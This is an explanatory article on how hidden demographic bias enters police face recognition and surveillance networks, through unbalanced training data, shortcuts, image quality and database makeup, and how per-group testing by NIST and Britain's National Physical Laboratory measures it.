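# Detecting hidden bias in opaque neural networks used for security and surveillance

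## How security networks judge people, and what a hidden bias is

Police forces and security agencies use neural networks to match faces against stored photographs and to flag fights, weapons or odd behaviour in camera footage. Some systems also score how dangerous a person or place seems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts over many training examples. Nobody writes its rules by hand, and usually nobody can work them out from the weights afterwards. If a network works worse for one group of people than for another, its operators may not find out for years.

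### A face search, step by step

Britain's Police National Database is a good example because the government has published a fair amount about it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, officers can search about 19 million custody photographs using software from the company Cognitec, and they run around 25,000 searches a month. A search starts after an incident, with a picture of somebody the police cannot name, such as a frame from CCTV or a doorbell camera. This picture is the probe image, and the stored photographs are the reference database. Searching a stored picture after the event is called retrospective facial recognition.

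The software first finds the face in the probe image and crops it. A neural network then turns the crop into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Companies rarely publish the internals of their products, but research systems show the usual design. The network in *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, takes a 112 by 112 pixel face image and outputs 512 numbers.

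Training determines what those 512 numbers stand for, without an engineer choosing their meanings. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the simplest form of this training. The training program gives the network two photographs. If they show the same person, it adjusts the weights to make the two embeddings more alike, and if they show different people, it adjusts the weights to make them less alike. *FaceNet* (Schroff, 2015) describes an early system of this kind, in which the distance between two embeddings measures how similar the faces are. What the network learns carries over to people who were not in the training data, which is why the police can use it on strangers.

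To compare the probe image with a stored photograph, the system compares their embeddings. The common measure is cosine similarity:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here x is the embedding of the probe image and y is the embedding of the stored photograph. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom corrects for their lengths as vectors. If each face had two numbers instead of 512, a probe of (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a stored face of (0.8, 0.6), but only 0.6 against one of (1, 0).

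NIST, the US standards agency that runs the best-known tests of face recognition software, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* that similarity scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.96 therefore does not mean a 96% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Each developer picks its own scale, from 0 to 1 in some products and from 300 to 10,000 in others, so scores from different products can't be compared.

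The software then ranks the stored photographs by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list. The operator can usually set how many candidates it returns and the match threshold, which is the score a photograph must reach to be included. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who checks it again. The Home Office treats the result as intelligence, not evidence, and requires officers to look for corroboration before they act.

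### Two error rates and one threshold

What counts as a good result depends on whether the person in the probe image is in the database at all. An investigator with a piece of CCTV footage cannot know this in advance, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, point out. If the person is not there, every candidate on the list is the wrong person. Testers therefore keep the two situations apart and report a rate for each, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

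$$\text{TPIR} = \frac{\text{searches for people in the database that return the right person}}{\text{all searches for people in the database}}$$

$$\text{FPIR} = \frac{\text{searches for people not in the database that return anyone above the threshold}}{\text{all searches for people not in the database}}$$

The FPIR counts searches and not faces, so a search that returns forty wrong candidates counts once.

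Suppose a tester searches for five people who are in the database and five who are not. For the first five, the correct photograph ranks first, with scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.78. For the other five, the most similar stranger scores 0.86, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.62. At a threshold of 0.75, the TPIR is 5/5 and the FPIR is 2/5. At 0.80 they are 4/5 and 1/5, and at 0.90 they are 2/5 and 0/5. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also some true ones, because the two sets of scores overlap.

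The same thing happens at full scale. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software against about 180,000 photographs, with 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.90 gave no false matches, but the software missed about 8% of the people who were in the database. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised the TPIR to 99.0% and the FPIR to 2.7%. Lowering it again to 0.70 raised the TPIR only to 99.8%, while almost a third of the searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody.

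The Home Office says the TPIR was over 99% at the setting police used. Based on the laboratory's figures, a rate that high suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches are no longer rare.

These figures come from fairly good photographs, and scores change with picture quality. In *UFPR-PEs*, same-person and different-person scores were almost perfectly separated for clear frontal faces but overlapped heavily for blurred, covered or side-on faces. Pangelinan and colleagues fixed a threshold on good mugshots and then degraded the probe images. In the worst conditions, that threshold picked out fewer than 2% of the people who were in the database.

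A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because, as NIST notes, it usually cannot adjust the threshold according to who is in the picture. If the network tends to give high scores to pairs of strangers from one group, people in that group will get more false matches than others at the same threshold.

Live facial recognition makes the same kind of comparison in real time. Cameras scan passers-by, the reference database is a shorter watchlist, and the system raises an alert instead of returning a long list. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the product had a TPIR of 89% at a threshold of 55 on its own scale. Its FPIR, the share of people not on the watchlist who set off a false alert, was about 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 faces on the watchlist and about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000, because every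 extra face is another chance of a false match.

A false match also affects different people in each case. In the street, the passer-by may have to explain themselves to an officer. In a retrospective search, somebody whose photograph was already in the database may come under suspicion, while the unknown person in the probe image is unaffected.

### Scores with no answer to check

There is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person, though an investigator may need other evidence to find it. A tester who knows the answer can count a network's errors. Threat scores are harder to test this way because there is often no correct answer to compare them with.

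Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, show how a network learns to produce one. They collected 1,900 surveillance videos. Half of them contained one of 13 kinds of event, such as fighting, shoplifting or an arrest, and the other half showed ordinary activity. The training labels covered whole videos only, so the network got no information about where in a video the event took place. The method cuts each video into segments, and the network gives every segment a score. Training then looks only at the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video and the highest-scoring segment of a normal one, and tries to push them apart by making this quantity small:

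$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \max_i f(a_i) + \max_j f(n_j)\right)$$

Here f is the score, the a's are segments of the anomalous video, and the n's are segments of the normal one. Two more terms keep the scores smooth over time and make high scores rare.

The labels came from ten annotators, who searched YouTube and LiveLeak with phrases like "car crash". The team threw out any video in which the anomaly was not clear. Sultani and colleagues acknowledge that anomalous behaviour is subjective and that the same act can be normal in one setting and anomalous in another. A high score therefore means that a segment resembles the footage these annotators picked, which does not establish that the people in it are a threat.

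Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, define the correct label for a video frame as a function of both the video and a supplied definition of "anomaly". Conventional benchmarks fix that definition in advance. Some newer detectors let the user type one in but may not follow it. In one such detector, Song and Lee tested a branch that never receives the definition. It scored within 1.2 points of the full model on a standard 100-point measure of ranking accuracy. When they changed the definition from shooting to explosion for a video that contained both, the full model's scores barely changed.

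A single research platform can contain both kinds of network. *City Sentinel* (Shabir, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a face module that reports a match when the cosine similarity passes 0.35, and a violence module that classifies each video frame as violent or not. The face module matched 91.2% of enrolled people, and the violence module was 82.1% accurate. The second figure measures agreement with whoever labelled the frames, so the two percentages are different kinds of measure.

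I would not push the contrast too far for every alert: a fire either happened or it did not.

Scores are hardest to check when they predict what a person might do. If the police step in, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, and the crime records that might be used to check the score can be biased too. Many tools that score people or places in this way are simpler statistical models, not neural networks, but they have the same problem.

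### Unreadable and undisclosed

The word "opaque" covers two problems. The first is that people can't interpret a network's weights. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most current public face recognition networks have tens of millions of them. An engineer can inspect every weight and still not know why a particular stranger scored 0.81.

The other problem is secrecy. The companies that build the leading face recognition systems disclose little about how the systems work or what data went into them, and some don't take part in NIST's voluntary tests. Public bodies also withhold information. The Home Office commissioned its test of the Cognitec software in winter 2023 and published the results in December 2025. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) a day later. It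 had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

A network counts as opaque if it is kept secret or if its weights are unreadable, and either problem can occur without the other. The face module in City Sentinel uses an openly available toolkit, but that doesn't make its weights any easier to read. A secret risk formula that adds up a few points for age and past arrests would be clear to anyone who got a copy. Disclosure rules can deal with secrecy, but they don't make weights readable.

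### What makes a bias hidden

The Federation of American Scientists calls a face recognition system biased against a group if it makes more errors on that group than on the general population. NIST prefers the term "demographic differential" because it says "bias" already has too many meanings. Applying either term requires counting errors, which is often impossible with threat scores, so the definition must also cover differences in treatment. A detector that flags one group more often than another for standing on the same corner is biased, even if nobody can tell which flags were wrong.

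The difference also has to be systematic, not due to chance. In the Corsight test, with the watchlist enlarged to 180,000 faces and the threshold at 55, only three of the 401 volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. None was White, but three alerts are too few to show a systematic difference. The cause can also lie outside the network. NIST points out that a group with more photographs in the database offers more chances of a false match. The people affected are no better off than if the network's weights were the cause.

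A hidden bias is a systematic difference of this kind that neither a system's users nor its ordinary tests have detected. Averages easily hide such differences. Suppose a system runs 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, 900 for people from group A and 100 for people from group B. If nine of the group A searches and ten of the group B searches return a false match, the overall FPIR is 1.9%, but the rate is 1% for group A and 10% for group B. The officers who run the searches will not spot the difference either, because they see one candidate list at a time and a wrong face on it looks like an ordinary mistake.

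The choice of threshold can also hide a bias. At a threshold of 0.90, the National Physical Laboratory found no false matches for any group, so a tester who looked only at the FPIR would have seen nothing wrong. The TPIR already differed between ethnic groups at 0.90, but differences in false matches appeared only at lower thresholds. The Police National Database had offered face searches since 2013, ten years before the Home Office commissioned the test. Once the laboratory had measured the bias, it was no longer hidden in this sense but undisclosed, which requires different remedies.

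Researchers hold four main views on how to find a hidden bias. Some would test the system on people whose identity and group are known, and compare error rates across groups. Others would work out which features of an image or a record the network relies on, and ask whether those features should matter. A third group would rather replace opaque networks with interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. A fourth would audit how the system is used, because bias can also come from how people choose whom to search for, where they put the cameras and what officers do with a match.

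## How bias enters from the training data and goes unnoticed

Which of these methods works depends on how the bias got into the network. Often it comes from the training data, which can happen even if the people who train the network make no obvious mistake.

### Small groups count for little

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Developers usually minimise the average loss over all the training examples. If the examples come from several groups, that average is a weighted sum, which *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives as:

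$$R(h) = \sum_{G} \pi_G \, R_G(h)$$

Here h is the network, π_G is the share of examples from group G, and R_G(h) is the average loss on those examples. Suppose 95% of the faces come from group A and 5% from group B. Lowering group A's loss by 0.01 reduces the overall average as much as lowering group B's loss by 0.19. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper about the automated scoring of English language learners, shows that a group's contribution to each training step is likewise proportional to its share of the sample. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, concluded that minority groups therefore tend to have a higher loss. Their example was non-native speakers using speech recognition.

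Face datasets have often represented the world's population unevenly. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2019) reports that East Asia and India account for 8% of commonly used training data but 44% of the world's population.

More training on the same data doesn't necessarily help. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* includes a short proof that if a model has the lowest possible average loss, any model with different group losses does worse on at least one group. At that minimum, a developer can help one group only by accepting a worse result for another, or by changing the data or the type of network. Real training stops short of the minimum, so there is usually some room to improve one group's results without worsening another's.

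Developers can also change the loss they minimise. When their data is unbalanced, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, weight each group's loss so that all groups count equally. But if the data contains only 50 people from group B, the network still has only those 50 people to learn from for that group, however heavily they are weighted.

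### Why strangers from one group get similar scores

A face recognition network has to give different people different embeddings. In ArcFace, a widely used training method that Linghu and colleagues describe, each person in the training data has a centre point. Training moves the embeddings of that person's photographs towards this centre and away from other people's centres. If the data includes thousands of people from group A, the network needs features that distinguish them from one another. If it includes only a few people from group B, the network can mostly meet the training objective for them with features that separate group B from everybody else. The Federation of American Scientists gives an extreme case. A network whose training data included only one Black person would probably associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn what distinguishes one Black person from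 another.

Two strangers from group B then get embeddings that are too close together, so their similarity score is too high. Even a small shift in scores can greatly change the false match rate, which is the share of stranger pairs that count as matches. This rate is per comparison, whereas the FPIR is per search. Suppose the scores of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.10 in group A and on 0.15 in group B. At a threshold of 0.4, the false match rate is about 0.14% in group A and 0.62% in group B, or 4.6 times as high. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers both rates, but the ratio grows to about 7.

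Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, tested what happens when a racial group is missing from the training data. They trained the same type of network 16 times on different data. Most of the training sets came from BUPT-Balancedface, which has about 7,000 people in each of four racial categories. They tested each network on 6,000 same-person pairs and 6,000 different-person pairs from each category. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

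| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | All pairs together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four groups | 94.85 | 94.37 | 96.97 | 95.48 | 95.13 |
| Without African faces | 83.05 | 93.30 | 96.03 | 94.23 | 86.56 |
| Without Asian faces | 93.75 | 85.60 | 96.32 | 94.45 | 90.39 |
| Without Caucasian faces | 93.57 | 93.92 | 92.08 | 94.72 | 92.88 |
| Without Indian faces | 94.23 | 94.65 | 96.55 | 92.05 | 93.42 |
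| MS1MV3 (76% Caucasian, about four times larger) | 96.75 | 96.42 | 99.02 | 97.32 | 97.07 |

Leaving African faces out of the training set cut accuracy on African pairs by almost 12 points and on the other groups by about 1. It also shrank the training set by a quarter, but that can't be the main reason for the larger drop, because accuracy on the other groups barely fell.

The last column, where all the pairs share one threshold, is more interesting for police use than the four group columns, where each group has its own best threshold. Without African faces in training, the four group accuracies average 91.65%, but a shared threshold gives only 86.56%. With all four groups in training, sharing a threshold lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. The missing group's scores were therefore less reliable and also fell in a different range, so a threshold that suited the other groups did not suit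 it.

Linghu and colleagues tested the mechanism by keeping the training data the same and changing the training loss. They added a term that pushes apart the most similar embeddings of different people in the same group. They measured inequality in false match rates with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if every false match falls in one group. On Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), a test set of 800 people, the new term lowered the coefficient from 0.64 to 0.34 for a large network, but only from 0.44 to 0.42 for a smaller one.

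### Shortcuts and proxies

Training favours any feature that lowers the loss, including features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. Researchers call these features shortcuts. In the example above, dark skin is a shortcut because it identifies the one Black person perfectly until a second Black person appears.

The same could happen in a violence detector. If most of its training clips of fights come from dim street cameras and most of its ordinary clips come from bright shops, the network can get a low loss by detecting darkness. It will then give higher threat scores to people who walk past a badly lit corner. If those people mostly belong to one group, the detector is biased against that group, even though the training data contains no group labels. A test on clips from the same sources will not expose the problem, because darkness predicts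 the label there too.

A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute such as race. Suppose 80% of group B and 10% of group A live in one district, and a risk tool adds 10 points for living there. Group B gets 8 extra points on average and group A gets 1, although the tool has no race column. A points tool like this is not a neural network, but a network can learn the same association. (Biased arrest records can distort the points as well, which is a separate problem.)

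A face recognition network has no race column to delete. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) took a network trained to recognise individuals, left its weights unchanged and added one layer to sort its embeddings into four ethnic categories. This worked far better than training a new network to do the sorting, which means the embeddings already contained a lot of information about ethnicity. Some developers try to remove such information during training, but according to Linghu and colleagues, this often makes the network worse at recognising people because the information helps to tell them apart.

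Finding this information in a network doesn't prove that the network is biased. Kolla and Savadamuthu found that faces from racial groups missing from the training data formed more distinct clusters than faces from groups the networks had trained on. They had expected the opposite. The result fits the previous mechanism, in which a network lumps unfamiliar faces together.

### Differences in the pictures and the database

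Photographs of some groups can show the face less clearly than photographs of others. The Federation of American Scientists says that darker skin may need different lighting to bring out the structure of the face, and that longer hair can cover more of the face in photographs of women.

Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, built a test set from the same source as BFW but kept only clear, frontal, moderately lit photographs. They set a threshold using white men and applied it to everyone. In BFW, Asian women had 53 times the false match rate of white men, and Black women had 36 times. In the cleaner set, the ratios were 16 and 30. Poor image quality therefore seems to explain much of the gap for Asian women but little of it for Black women. Wu and Bowyer also removed photographs filed under the wrong name, which may account for some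 of the reduction.

Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight face recognition systems on 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On simulated CCTV and video, European faces produced very few false matches, while the rate for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces was two to three times the average. Statistical corrections for image quality, age, gender and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry on scores between strangers only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. Poor images seem to expose a difference between groups that is hidden in good ones. Real faces showed a similar pattern, but the effect was half as large with a second image generator, so its direction is more certain than its size.

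Bias can also enter before the comparison starts, when the software looks for a face in the picture. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) found that face detectors performed notably worse on Black people's faces. Excluding Black people from the training data widened the gap between groups more than excluding any other ethnic group did.

The reference database adds a difference even if the network is equally good for everyone. Let f be the false match rate for one comparison, and n the number of stored photographs from the same group as the person in the probe image. If the comparisons are independent and false matches only occur within a group, then:

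$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If the chance of a false match in a single comparison (f) is one in a million, searching 10,000 photographs gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 1%, and searching 100,000 gives about 9.5%. A group with ten times as many photographs in a police database therefore gets nearly ten times as many false matches per search. This difference comes from the number of photographs, so changing the training data will not fix it.

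### Does balanced training data help?

The obvious remedy for under-representation is to train on equal numbers of faces from each group, and some evidence supports it. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian ones. It also reports that Microsoft greatly improved a gender classifier's performance on Black women by balancing the training data.

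But balance did not equalise accuracy in the table above. With all four groups equally represented, Caucasian accuracy was still 2.6 points higher than Asian accuracy. The network trained on MS1MV3, which is 76% Caucasian and has about four times as many photographs, had almost the same spread between groups and was more accurate for each of them. A large unbalanced dataset can therefore serve every group better than a small balanced one, but because the datasets differ in size, the comparison doesn't show that balance is useless.

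In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 89 mixes of the four groups, keeping every mix at 5,000 people with 18 photographs per person. The variance between the groups' accuracies was 13.53 for the even mix and 8.24 for a mix with 30% African faces, with practically the same average accuracy. They concluded that balanced training data is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for balanced results.

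I would not read much into that one comparison, because changing less than 2% of the people in the mix sometimes changed the variance by almost 3. I trust the experiments on single groups more, because their results are averages of five runs. A network trained only on Caucasian faces got 76.4% of the Asian pairs right, while one trained only on Asian faces got 71.8%, so the number of Asian faces in the training data can't explain that result.

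Part of the explanation may be that BUPT-Balancedface, the source of all these faces, balances the number of people in each group but not their pictures. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the image than African and Caucasian faces. In the test data, face sizes were similar for all four groups. Face size is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face to a standard size and still found gaps.

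Which people represent a category in the training data can also affect accuracy. Neto and colleagues removed half of the African identities from the same dataset. Accuracy on African pairs was 92.8% when they kept the half that their classifier rated most typical of the category, 91.9% when they kept a random half, and 90.0% when they kept the least typical half. The choice made almost no difference for Asian or Caucasian people, so keeping the most typical people doesn't work as a general method.

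*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) compared seven training sets with different proportions of women and men. Linghu and colleagues cite it, along with Kolla and Savadamuthu's work, as evidence that balancing training data is not enough.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure bias. Kolla and Savadamuthu calculate each group's accuracy with its own threshold, and Linghu and colleagues warn that this makes a network look fairer than it would be in use. When Linghu's group applied one threshold to everybody, balanced training data seemed to reduce bias on BFW. The Gini coefficient for false matches was 0.44 after balanced training and 0.82 after training on a larger, unbalanced dataset. On Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), the test set that Kolla and Savadamuthu used, it was 0.64 both times. But the RFW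 values change in steps of about 0.06, which suggests that they depend on only a dozen or so false matches. I therefore give the BFW result more weight, although a larger network trained on the same balanced data scored 0.64 on BFW.

Leaving a group out of the training data clearly does harm, but including equal numbers from each group does not guarantee equal error rates. A police force therefore can't tell whether a network is biased just from knowing that its supplier used balanced data.

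### How averages hide the difference

Suppose a police force runs 100,000 searches for people who are not in its database. Of these, 90% concern people from group A, with an FPIR of 0.1%, and 10% concern people from group B, with an FPIR of 3%. The overall rate is:

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 3\% = 0.39\%$$

That makes 390 searches with a false match, 300 of them for people from group B. Group B accounts for a tenth of the searches and 77% of the errors, yet the supplier can truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 0.4%. If group B's rate doubled to 6%, the overall rate would still be only 0.69%. The overall rate is a weighted sum, like the training loss, so a group that had little weight in training can also have little weight in testing.

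Accuracy can hide even more, because it combines false matches with missed ones. In a test with 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs from each group, a system might make 5 false matches and miss 15 true ones in group A, but make 15 false matches and miss 5 true ones in group B. It would be 90% accurate for both groups, but three times as likely to match two different people in group B.

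In *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (March 2026), Alsayed makes this argument about police face recognition. The paper discusses earlier research and evaluates one system, which had an overall accuracy of 75.5%. Alsayed compares the system's overall error rates with the lowest and highest rates among racial groups and among age groups.

| | Overall | Range by race | Range by age |
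| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 28.4% | 20.2–35.2% | 24.5–46.0% |
| False negative rate | 21.0% | 13.6–31.2% | 11.2–49.6% |

The accuracy figure gave no sign that the system missed almost half of the cases it should have caught in one age group. But Alsayed attributes the observations only to "classification-based systems", without naming the system, the dataset or the groups. The paper also does not give the number of people in each group, so some of the extremes may be due to chance. The overall rates imply that the system should have caught about 53% of the test cases, whereas hardly anybody who walks past a police camera is on the watchlist. The numbers illustrate how an average can hide a wide range of error rates, but they are not good evidence of how wide that range is in police face recognition.

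Averages can also mislead a court. Forensic laboratories sometimes convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score is if the pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts found that using the same conversion for everyone overstated this ratio for Indonesian faces and understated it for Northern European ones, with more than a fivefold difference between the two. The usual overall measure of the conversion's performance does not reveal such a shift.

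### Missing people, labels and reports

A breakdown by group only helps if the test contains enough people from each group. Suppose a test includes 50 searches for people from group B who are not in the database, and their true FPIR is 3%. The test still has about a one in five chance of finding no false matches for group B.

Test data often has the same gaps as training data. Geradts points out that face collections with realistic CCTV images are scarce, and that one of them, SCface, has just 130 people, mostly Croatian. BUPT-Balancedface and RFW are more diverse, but both come from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, so a network can do well on the test without processing a picture like those from a street camera.

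Software settings can also remove difficult images from a test. In Geradts's study, a commercial system at its default setting found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces in CCTV stills and video. If a tester counts only the images in which the software finds a face, the results leave out these failures.

Often nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. Moussi and colleagues had to label faces by hand because face detection datasets lacked this information. *Fairness Is in the Details* explains that anyone auditing an image dataset must first extract the sensitive features from the pictures and then allow for errors in that step. Even the standard research labels are rough. Wang and Deng sorted celebrities into four races using a nationality field from an online database and a commercial face analysis program.

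Everyday use doesn't fill these gaps. If an officer looks through a candidate list and rejects every face, the search may end there. Nobody can calculate an FPIR from such searches without recording them and later finding out who was in the probe image. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, had no procedure for tracking false alerts, according to a US government complaint that the Federation of American Scientists describes.

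Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data because it is secret. They can look at NIST's tests, which have found large differences in false positive rates between groups. But NIST does not use the reference databases of commercial systems, so its tests would miss any bias that comes from those databases.

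## The case for measuring errors group by group

An average error rate can hide differences between groups, so the most direct remedy is to count errors for each group separately. To do this, a tester runs the software on photographs of people whose identity and group are already on record. NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory both work this way.

Supporters of this method argue that testers can judge a network without understanding it. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a tester can mark each answer right or wrong without seeing the weights or the training data. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, describes the agency's tests in *Face Recognition* as "black box" and "IP-protecting". A company hands over working software and keeps its methods secret.

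Counting errors by group also tests other people's explanations. A developer may have good reasons to think that balanced training data has removed a bias and still be wrong, as the training experiments show. Operators can also use the error counts to set the match threshold. NIST advises them to set it for the group with the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR), so that the rate stays within the chosen limit for every group.

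### From Gender Shades to NIST's 2019 report

Researchers have reported differences in face recognition accuracy between groups for more than 30 years, but the subject became widely known through *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph performed much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. They did not test software that matches faces.

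*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) complained that people often cited gender classification results as evidence against face recognition. A gender classifier sorts one picture into categories that its developers chose in advance, while a face recognition system compares two embeddings produced by its network. Software could do one of these jobs badly for a group and the other well, so each needs its own test.

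According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition face-matching software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work, and that the mix of people in the mugshot database could have skewed the result. The ACLU answered that such an inaccurate default was itself dangerous. Both sides had a point, and the dispute shows why an error rate means little unless the threshold and database are also known.

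For NIST's 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The team kept each algorithm's threshold the same for every group, because operators do. Many academic studies had instead set a separate threshold for each group to equalize false positive rates, then compared only the missed matches. That procedure removes the difference in false positive rates, which matters most to people the police might wrongly suspect.

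With a fixed threshold, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed less than threefold. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had higher rates than men, though sex made less difference than race.

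The report also found that some very accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, which is good news that people quote less often. Because products varied so much, Grother and colleagues told operators to know their own algorithm and, ideally, to test it on their own pictures.

### How NIST tests now

NIST tests software on comparing two photographs and on searching a database. For the comparison test, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. The software compares good frontal portraits of strangers from the same group. Strangers from different groups rarely match, so including them would make every rate look lower. Each algorithm gets one threshold, at which 0.003% of stranger pairs match overall.

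The Federation of American Scientists analysed the results from March 2025 and found that the most accurate system falsely matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. Its false match rate was about one in 50 for the women and one in 15,000 for the men. Across the ten most accurate systems, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

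Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that these gaps persisted in NIST's latest one-to-one results, although the leading companies had changed places. In June, Grother presented a chart for an Innovatrics algorithm, covering only men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm falsely matched different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and different men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. The false match rate was therefore about 15 times higher for the men born in Ghana, even with sex and age held constant.

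The search test is closer to police use. NIST fills a database with about 728,000 border-crossing photographs of some 350,000 people, and searches it with about 858,000 better photographs from immigration offices. It divides people into eight groups, based on two sexes and four regions of birth. NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match, and measures the FPIR for the other seven groups at the same threshold.

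In one of NIST's examples, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 40% of searches using East Asian women's photos returned a false match. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. With a third algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. Grother's 2026 slides include an FPIR of one in 16 for East Asian women, at a threshold meant to give one in 500.

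The mix of people in NIST's database affects all these figures. It holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST corrects for this imbalance by dividing a group's FPIR by its number of photographs, which gives an approximate false match rate for a single comparison. If we use the number of people as a rough substitute for the number of photographs, the 200-fold gap for East Asian women shrinks to about 60-fold, while the 19-fold gap for West African women grows to about 50-fold. Most of the difference between the two original gaps therefore comes from the makeup of the database.

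NIST therefore warns that its FPIR figures do not carry over to other databases. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was less careful when it announced in August that it was in the "Top Tier in Fairness" for FPIR in NIST's search test. This may well be true of NIST's database, but a police force whose database contains a different mix of people still has to test the product on that database.

One-to-one results don't always predict search results either. Some search products rescale each score according to how the probe image compares with the whole database. If a face gets high scores against many strangers, the software can lower all those scores. Other products use shortcuts that avoid most of the comparisons. These methods may be how some products keep false positives steady across groups, and they are a good reason to test a search product by running searches.

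### Large ratios and small numbers

Whether a 358-fold difference in error rates matters depends on how common the errors are. The absolute difference between two error rates is the larger minus the smaller, and the relative difference is the larger divided by the smaller. Between the older West African women and the Eastern European men, the absolute difference is about 2 percentage points. If both rates fell to a hundredth of their present level, the absolute difference would be about 0.02 points, but the relative difference would still be 358.

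Absolute differences in error rates between groups have shrunk as face recognition has improved, and people who think the bias problem is nearly solved tend to focus on these differences. The Federation of American Scientists partly agrees. If software makes one mistake in a billion attempts for one group and two in a billion for another, the difference hardly matters. Absolute differences may soon be the right measure for phone unlocking.

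Each police search involves many comparisons, so even a very low false match rate can produce many false matches. Wider use can also increase the number of errors even while the error rate falls. Police also use worse pictures than NIST does, and the Federation argues that a large ratio between groups' error rates under good conditions may indicate a large absolute difference under bad ones. For criminal investigations, the Federation's argument seems the stronger one, though it is a prediction about poor photographs, not a measurement.

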